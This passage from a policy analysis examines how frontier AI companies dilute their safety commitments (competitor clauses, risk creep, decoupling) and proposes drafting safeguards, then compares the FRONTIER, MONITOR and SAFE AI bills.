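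The timing of xAI's earlier changes is harder to interpret. The company added "may" to each step of its emergency plan in August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law. Its lawyers could have been preparing for the bill, but there is no public evidence that they were.

Legal risk can also discourage a company from weakening its safeguards, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). A company that drops a safeguard because a rival has none will find it hard to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Arguing that the rival would have caused the same harm may not help either. The brief gives the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have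 fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

Fear of liability is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because lawyers' advice to clients is confidential and a law firm is unlikely to publish advice to promise as little as possible. The law firm ZwillGen publicly advised developers to combine their policies in one framework and comply with it rigorously, because misleading statements may now lead to civil liability. Anthropic and OpenAI instead kept separate documents for legal compliance.

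### Industry influence

Industry influence is better documented. A California committee wrote that the legislature had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine public and industry proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It also reported that New York's audit requirement met "fierce opposition" before it was dropped from the bill.

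Companies did not always get their way. The final European code requires outside evaluations of models, although industry representatives complained that this went beyond the AI Act. A company can skip the evaluation only if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable experts. Illinois also kept its requirement for yearly audits.

Similar wording can also arise without companies dictating it. CSIS prefers the term "coevolution", because the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in several of these processes. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Legislators may also copy an existing practice because they know companies can carry it out. In New York, Governor Hochul's rewrite reportedly went further than the main trade association wanted, which lobbying alone doesn't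 explain well.

A better test of company influence would compare each amendment with dated submissions from companies. If a company asked for a change and the next draft adopted its wording, the company probably influenced the draft. The European drafters attributed their changes to feedback in general, so their explanations can't be used for this comparison.

### How competitor clauses spread

A commitment's own terms can also allow competition to weaken it. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risk with the risk from rivals' models.

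| Company | What it compared its model with | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival's model at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models with weaker security | Lower security |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | A lower risk rating |
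| Microsoft | Available tools, including open-weight models | A lower estimate of added capability |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | A lower estimate of added capability |

The comparisons at Microsoft and Amazon are the least explicit. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced their wording, but OpenAI's clause remains in force. All six companies introduced or broadened these provisions between October 2024 and April 2025. They may have been reacting to the same commercial pressure or copying each other, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

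All these clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack in a given year would be 1 percent without advanced AI. Five companies each promise not to release a model that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from models already available. The companies release their models one after another, each a little more capable than the last, and attackers always use the best one.

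| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added to the previous model's risk | Added to the original 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

The risk has doubled even though every company has kept its promise. After fifteen such releases, it would reach 4 percent. If the companies had measured against the original 1 percent, the second company would have had to add safeguards before releasing its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual rise "risk creep". The Forum is an industry body, and its members at the time were the same six companies that had these clauses.

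A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a capable model without them can also lower standards suddenly, because every company with such a clause may relax its safeguards at once. If the rival later fixes its model, the models released with weaker safeguards remain available, and each company can cite the others as a reason not to strengthen its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this process but might not stop it.

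### Are the comparisons sound?

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably do any of this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it would know far less about a rival's model. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, so a company could easily underestimate them.

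Even with perfect information, a second unguarded model can add risk. It adds no misuse risk only if attackers already know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, increase with the number of people using unsafe models. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 2 percent.

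The brief notes that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biosecurity is a closer parallel, since one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are under strict oversight. These arguments are about what could go wrong, and the brief doesn't measure how much risk the clauses have added.

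The argument for the clauses is that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep to such a standard without common standards across the industry. In the example above, a second company that held back would lose customers, and the risk would still rise if a third company released a similar model.

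This is a serious argument, although it comes from the companies that would benefit. It supports common rules more strongly than it supports letting each company decide when to relax its own. Williams and colleagues add that careful companies may gain customers, staff and influence over regulation, so their disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

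*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies don't always make clear which baseline they use. Anthropic's 2025 policy used two baselines. The company judged a model's danger against 2023 technology, but could consider rivals' safeguards when deciding how much protection the model needed.

### When policy and practice separate

A company can also escape a commitment without editing it. Sociologists call this decoupling, a term from Meyer and Rowan (1977), *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because society considers them proper, whether or not they help with the work. A safety department, for instance, can bring an organization legitimacy and protect it from accusations of negligence even if it prevents no accidents.

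When the formal rules get in the way of the work, the organization keeps the rules but lets its practice differ from them. It keeps its goals vague, avoids collecting data on results and makes inspections ceremonial. Hospitals, in one of their examples, treat patients but try to ignore information about cure rates. Staff and outsiders sustain the arrangement by assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

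Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. This is probably true of AI safety, because a year without a catastrophe doesn't prove that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised, although the company had not withdrawn the pledge. Wang and colleagues could find public evidence that companies had followed through on only about half of what they promised the White House, though missing evidence doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which models companies' incentives, predicts this kind of partial compliance where outsiders have weak rights to audit.

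The theory explains revisions less well. If Anthropic's policy had been purely ceremonial, the company could have left the pause commitment in place and ignored it. It rewrote the policy partly because the old thresholds might have forced it to act, so the text did constrain the company somewhat. In autumn 2026, Anthropic even did more than any written duty required when it delayed training.

Research on responsible AI more broadly is similarly cautious. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes "ethics washing" as a gap between principles and practice, so a policy isn't suspect just because it improves a company's reputation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) concludes only that symbolic compliance may already be emerging.

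### When company practice shapes the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how symbols of compliance can change the law itself. American civil rights law banned discrimination in general terms, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. They created grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which managers and lawyers, and eventually judges, came to treat as signs of compliance. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates help determine its meaning.

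*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and the ruling depended on something nobody could observe directly. A judge might therefore infer fair treatment from the existence of a grievance procedure, even where the employer had discriminated.

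AI law has some of the same features, including terms such as "appropriate" and "adequate" and results that are hard to observe. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) argues that AI policy is clearly subject to legal endogeneity. The danger would be that a court or regulator accepts a framework or a board committee as proof that the safeguards work.

So far, though, events have followed a different order. The employers Edelman studied reshaped a law after it passed, whereas California's legislators built company-written frameworks into SB 53 from the start. Courts have had less than a year to interpret that law. The attorney general, the only official who can seek fines under it, is also far more powerful than a typical employee suing an employer. In Europe, the Commission itself has begun to interpret the code.

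*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), discussing Edelman's theory, points out that companies' interpretations of a law aren't always harmful. A developer could respond to a vague duty with better tests than legislators would have thought to require.

### Five institutional signs

Some arrangements make a commitment easier to weaken, whatever the motive. In the most common one, the company alone interprets and revises its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that executives usually have the final say. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions, which is a real but internal check. Because nearly every developer has sole control over its commitments, this arrangement doesn't help much in predicting which of them will weaken one.

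Revisions just before a release deserve more suspicion. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it activated the safeguards that the rule governed. But companies release models so often that some revisions will fall close to a release by chance. If a company released a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random date would have a 23 percent chance of landing in the two weeks before one, so about two in eight revisions would. Suspicious timing is therefore a reason to examine a change closely, and it is stronger evidence if the old rule would have delayed that model.

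A company may also choose and pay whoever checks its work. The White House accord lets companies appoint their own auditors, and none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. This gives reviewers an incentive to be lenient, but doesn't prove that any of them were. For example, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's Risk Report even though Anthropic could have vetoed it.

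The team responsible for a commitment may lose staff or authority. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team in 2026, though the company disputes the latter. A reorganisation can spread safety work across a company without reducing it. To judge whether the work has been reduced, outsiders would need to know how many people do it, what resources they have and whether they can still delay a release. Companies rarely publish all of that.

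Finally, there may be nobody to settle a dispute. No independent body could decide whether OpenAI had broken its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex before the release, or whether Anthropic's new policy fits its Seoul commitments. Legislation only partly solves the problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, notes that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. When nobody has ruled on whether a company kept its commitments, a lack of recorded violations is weak evidence that it did.

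## How drafters can guard against dilution

Drafters can't stop a determined company or legislature from abandoning a commitment, but they can make the change slower, more visible and harder to excuse. Each of the seven devices below might have helped in a case where a commitment weakened or failed.

| Device | Feature it mainly protects | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable threshold with a default for inconclusive tests | Precision and consequence | OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex |
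| Minimum contents set by law | Precision | Frameworks written for SB 53 |
| Escape clause requiring notice, reasons and outside approval | Obligation | Anthropic's wider exit in version 2.0 |
| Published comparison and waiting period | Revisability | xAI's removal of its numerical limits |
| Ban on lowering the standard | Obligation and scope | Anthropic's narrower rule on insiders |
| Checker whom the company does not choose | Verification | The White House accord |
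| Whistleblower protection | Verification | The RubyGems attack, which OpenAI did not report to the EU |

### Thresholds with a default

A usable threshold specifies the test, the result that counts as reaching it, the effort testers must make, and what happens if the result is unclear. The last item is easy to overlook, but tests of dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive, and without a default the company can act on whichever reading it prefers. Drafters can set a default in one sentence: "If testing has not ruled out that the model has reached the threshold, the company will treat it as having done so."

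Companies have followed this rule when they chose to, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI did the opposite and benefited from the lack of a robust test for autonomy.

Medicine offers some evidence for setting the test in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large American heart and lung trials from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome publicly before starting. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 later ones. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, but the drop is what one would expect if some researchers had previously picked the most flattering outcome after seeing their results.

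A default will sometimes delay a harmless model. It also faces the main objection to strict promises, which Anthropic raised against its own old policy. If crossing a threshold is very expensive, a company has a motive not to admit that it has crossed one. A default partly reverses that motive, because doubt about a model's safety costs the company money that better tests can save. But the company could still run easy tests and declare the model safe, so the clause should also set a minimum standard of testing and require an outsider to check that the company meets it.

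Drafters can also make the first consequence mild. They might require only a confidential report to a regulator and tighter internal access after an early warning, and reserve a pause for a model whose safeguards are failing. American aviation offers pilots a similar incentive, since those who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension.

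### Minimum contents set by law

A law that lets companies write their own frameworks can still specify what those frameworks must contain. For each threshold, it could require the framework to state the test, the result that triggers safeguards, the job title of the person responsible and the action that follows. SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vaguely, but a vague framework would violate a law with these requirements.

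Legislators can leave the details to regulators. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have given a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). New York's new office may be able to do something similar by regulation.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works for AI. OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation, which suggests that legal minimums can widen what companies cover, but it doesn't show that they make companies more precise.

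A legal minimum also partly answers the main objection, because a company can no longer respond to strict rules by promising nothing. It may still promise only the minimum, or keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, as OpenAI does. To discourage this, a law could require each company to list all its public promises about catastrophic risk and report each year whether it has kept, changed or dropped them. The state would fine companies for omissions and false answers, but not for missing a voluntary goal.

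A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wants to go further. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), it asked for binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. This would remove the companies' incentive to write weak rules for themselves. But officials would have to decide what to require while the science is immature and the companies have most of the evidence.

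### Escape clauses that cost something to use

The best-known argument for escape clauses comes from trade. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled governments that gain from low tariffs but can't predict how hard their industries will later press for protection. If an agreement has no escape clause, a government under enough pressure will break it, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise tariffs temporarily, accept a penalty, and stay in the agreement.

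An escape clause works only if using it has moderate consequences. If there are none, governments will leave whenever they like, and the agreement will mean little. If the consequences are too severe, governments will break the agreement as if it had no escape clause. With moderate consequences, governments are more willing to sign and the agreement tends to last longer. An escape clause can therefore help answer the objection that strict promises discourage companies from promising anything.

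This theoretical result about states applies imperfectly to AI companies. Governments can see each other's tariffs and retaliate, but nobody can impose a comparable penalty on an AI company that weakens its own safeguards. The text of a commitment therefore has to make weakening it harder. World Trade Organization rules on emergency import limits, for example, require a government to investigate publicly, publish its findings and normally lift the limits within four years, or eight with an extension.

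The equivalent in a safety framework would be advance notice, written reasons, approval from outside the company, and an end date. METR's 2023 proposal also required the company to admit the danger. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but no outside approval.

People harmed by the model could use the required admission of danger against the company in court, so a company might deny that it is using the clause at all. Requiring outside approval helps because a second party then knows what the company has asked to do, but it also adds delay. The clause should say that safeguards stay in place until the outside party answers.

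### Comparisons and waiting periods

A company could promise to publish the old and new texts of its framework side by side, give a reason for each weaker provision, and wait 60 days before applying the changes. During that time, employees, customers and regulators could object. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change within 30 days after making it. By then, the company may already have released a model under the new rules.

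The old text should also still apply to any model that has already entered testing. Under this provision, Anthropic could not have narrowed its rule on insiders just before the rule took effect. It would have had to meet the old standard or postpone the release.

A duty to give reasons can make a safety rule harder to drop when someone enforces it, as a case from American administrative law shows. In 1981 the federal car safety regulator withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to use mostly detachable automatic belts, and the regulator doubted that these would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal, partly because doubts about detachable belts did not explain why the regulator had also given up on airbags. Similarly, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause,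 its argument about ambiguous biology tests did not fully explain the decision.

Courts can demand such reasons from federal agencies because a statute requires them. A company's voluntary promise to explain itself is weaker, but it still gives critics something definite to ask for. The main drawback is that the procedure takes time, which could also delay improvements. Drafters can avoid that delay by letting stricter rules take effect at once and applying the waiting period only to changes that weaken a feature.

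### Forbidding a lower standard

The most direct defence is a clause that bars revisions from reducing protection, but it is also the most likely to backfire. It could lock in a mistaken threshold, and a company that can never weaken its commitments will promise less at the outset.

Drafters can reduce both problems by specifying the result a company must achieve and letting it choose the method. A clause could say, "The company may replace any test or safeguard once an independent evaluator confirms that the replacement protects people at least as well." Under such a clause, xAI could have replaced its limit on dishonesty with a better test of misalignment, but not simply removed the limit.

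European transport regulators apply a comparable principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues say it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. OpenAI's competitor clause only requires the company to stay ahead of a rival that lacks comparable safeguards, which could be a much lower standard.

Qualifiers can also cause such clauses to fail. A trade agreement between the United States and several Central American countries forbids a sustained or recurring failure to enforce labour laws "in a manner affecting trade". In 2017 an arbitration panel found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting workers at several employers. The United States still lost, because it had not shown a pattern of failures with the required effect on trade. Similarly, a promise not to weaken safeguards "materially"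 could let an AI company weaken them without breaking the promise.

### Checkers the company does not choose

The evidence for changing who selects and pays an auditor is unusually good. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy.

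These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of auditor alone. Pollution is also much easier to measure than a model's willingness to deceive. But drafters could copy all of the changes by having developers pay into a fund, a public body assign auditors, and a second team repeat some of the auditors' work.

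The July FRONTIER bill took a middle course. The largest developers would have chosen and hired independent verification organisations licensed by the government. The government could have seen unredacted records at any time, and Congress's auditors would have reported every year on whether the organisations were independent of the AI industry. Licensing would keep a company from hiring an unqualified verifier, but the company could still choose the most lenient licensed one.

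Outside review is hard to require because few people can evaluate frontier models. Anthropic cited the lack of established organisations as a reason to require it only in some cases. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by promising to hire outside reviewers, which would show demand for their work. Companies may also share less with an assigned auditor than with one they trust, so the clause should guarantee access to the relevant models, records and staff.

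### Protecting people who report problems

Employees may see what a company doesn't show its auditors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17 percent of the cases to light, more than either auditors or the federal securities regulator. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties as a result.

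Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. Such rewards would do less under SB 53, because a share of a fine that can't exceed $1 million is small compared with the pay of a senior AI researcher. Protection from retaliation probably matters more there.

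Whistleblower protection at AI companies should cover all employees and contractors, and apply to breaches of the company's own safety framework as well as breaches of law. Otherwise, an engineer who knows that a promised test never took place may have no protected way to report it. A confidential channel to a regulator would limit leaks of trade secrets and dangerous technical details. The regulator would still need enough experts to distinguish a real breach from a disagreement between colleagues.

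### A competitor clause, redrafted

OpenAI's competitor clause is one of the more careful clauses of its kind, but it leaves every judgment to the company, including whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether weaker safeguards at OpenAI would meaningfully raise the overall risk. A stronger version might read:

> (1) OpenAI will not weaken a safeguard because of another developer's conduct except under this section. (2) OpenAI may propose a weaker safeguard if another developer has released a model that meets the same High or Critical threshold and lacks comparable safeguards. An independent evaluator must test that model and confirm both facts in writing. If the evaluator cannot reach a conclusion, OpenAI's safeguard stays in place. (3) The evaluator must also find that the change, combined with all earlier changes under this section, would not meaningfully increase the risk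 of severe harm. (4) Whatever other developers do, OpenAI will keep its model weights at security level SL3 or higher, meet the published pass mark for blocking help with mass-casualty weapons, and monitor all large-scale internal use. (5) OpenAI's board must approve the change. At least 30 days before it takes effect, OpenAI will publish the old and new safeguards side by side, its reasons, the evaluator's report and an estimate of the remaining risk. (6) The change ends after 90 days, or 14 days after the other developer withdraws its model or adopts comparable safeguards, whichever comes first. To renew it, OpenAI must repeat every step. (7) A public body will choose the evaluator and set the fee, which OpenAI will pay. OpenAI may ask the evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker, but may not otherwise edit or delay the report. (8) Employees and contractors may tell the evaluator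 in confidence if they believe OpenAI has not met these conditions, and OpenAI will not retaliate against them.

| Paragraph | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes this section the only route | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can now take rivals' models into account without invoking the clause |
| 2 | Covers only released models, adds an outside test and a default | Outsiders can't easily test a private model, and a rival's own claims may be incomplete or exaggerated |
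| 3 | Adds up successive changes | Several small increases in risk can make a large one |
| 4 | Sets a minimum | Staying ahead of a rival with no safeguards requires very little |
| 5 | Requires reasons and notice before the change | The present clause sets no date for the acknowledgement |
| 6 | Adds an end date | A weaker safeguard could otherwise outlast the reason for it |
| 7 | Takes the choice of evaluator away from OpenAI | OpenAI now judges whether it has met its own conditions |
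| 8 | Protects staff who report a breach | The evaluator may not see everything that employees see |

If a rival released a model without safeguards on 1 March, the present clause would let OpenAI lower its own safeguards as soon as OpenAI itself had confirmed the facts. Under the new version, if the evaluator took three weeks and OpenAI published everything the next day, OpenAI could lower its safeguards from around 21 April and would have to restore them by 20 July. It would still have to meet the pass mark for weapons throughout.

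The outside test is feasible in principle, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models, but no public body is responsible for choosing the evaluators. Paragraph 3 counts only OpenAI's own changes, so stopping several companies from each adding a little risk would take a common rule. OpenAI could also avoid the procedure by deciding that its model was below High, so the clause needs a threshold backed by a default.

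### Can existing law enforce public promises?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct, then paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC alleged that it had violated the order. The FTC often can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement and can impose a large penalty only if the company breaks the resulting order.

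In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing, and as of early December the FTC does not appear to have brought a case against either company or announced any finding.

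To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. A false claim that "outside experts test every model before release" could meet that standard, but "we may seek outside input" almost certainly couldn't. A company that openly announces a weaker policy is also not deceiving anyone about its future conduct. Existing law is therefore better suited to catching secret breaches of precise promises than to preventing open dilution.

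In a more ambitious California suit, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The court does not appear to have ruled on these allegations.

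California's main unfair competition law may pose an early obstacle, since it generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Even a victory would reveal little about safety frameworks, because the suit seeks to stop development whether or not the companies have kept their promises.

The suit also raises a version of the main objection to strict promises, which is that executives may stop giving candid warnings if those warnings become evidence against them. A law could limit this by protecting risk assessments that a company files honestly with a regulator, while penalising it heavily for concealing a danger. That protection should not cover the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility just by predicting an accident.

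### The FRONTIER Act's revisions

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

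The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began in June as part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the draft would have protected whistleblowers and, for three years, overridden state laws on developing AI models and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, $100 million a year.

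Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, with four cosponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). This version dropped the whistleblower protections and gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary instead of CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill did little more than define the post, and left out the earlier draft's funding and its power to pay technical experts above normal government rates. A regulator without money or specialists would struggle to use even strong powers.

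Other parts of the July bill were stricter than state law. Developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and large ones would have needed a yearly audit. The maximum fine for breaking these rules would have been $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million for the whole violation. A developer that defied an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could have been fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

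But the bill's central standard was loose. It defined protection as acceptable if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a large risk by predicting even larger benefits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only for an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and had to justify the order if the developer challenged it. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

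Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text still to come (Targeted News Service). The revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, so a weak federal rule would not replace a better state one. This change substantially improves protection but may have reduced support, because Obernolte is not formally backing the new version. Hashim and colleagues say Trahan is still talking to him.

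Companies are also proposing federal rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anyone tracing industry influence can compare that draft with whatever Congress writes next.

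### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI compared

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. It is still a discussion draft. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

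The grades below are provisional because all three texts may change. The FRONTIER grades combine the details of the July bill with what is known of the November revision.

| Feature | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Middling: companies follow their own frameworks, with no binding federal safety standards | Strong: no release without approval | Strong: models must meet government standards |
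| Precision | Middling: exact deadlines, but a loose test of acceptable risk | Middling: a clear approval step, with evaluations left to the regulator | Middling: standards still to be written |
| Scope | Middling: internal use included, but the main duties fall on the biggest spenders | Middling: centred on release | Strong: internal use, release and the pace of development |
| Verification | Strong: audits and licensed verifiers, though developers hire them | Strong: independent verification organisations | Strong: government evaluators inside companies |
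| Consequence | Middling: large fines, but suspension only for imminent catastrophe | Strong: the model stays unreleased | Strong: the government can block release, and developers are liable for some harms |
| Revisability | Middling: companies can rewrite their frameworks above a federal minimum | Strong: companies cannot change the approval rule | Strong: the government sets the standards |

The bills differ most in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. Under MONITOR, the company has to wait for approval, so a model stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. Under FRONTIER, the company can go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent risk and can defend that finding. MONITOR's default is safer, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold back useful models for months.

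SAFE AI is the only one of the three that addresses how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, or the resources they put into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's slowdown in November was voluntary, and a rule like this could have made a slowdown compulsory for every developer. But the draft only permits CAISI to impose such limits, so a reluctant government could choose not to.

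The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of SAFE AI's other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Company policies can change several times in that period. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026. If Congress keeps the delay, it could require companies to keep their present safeguards until the government's standards take effect.
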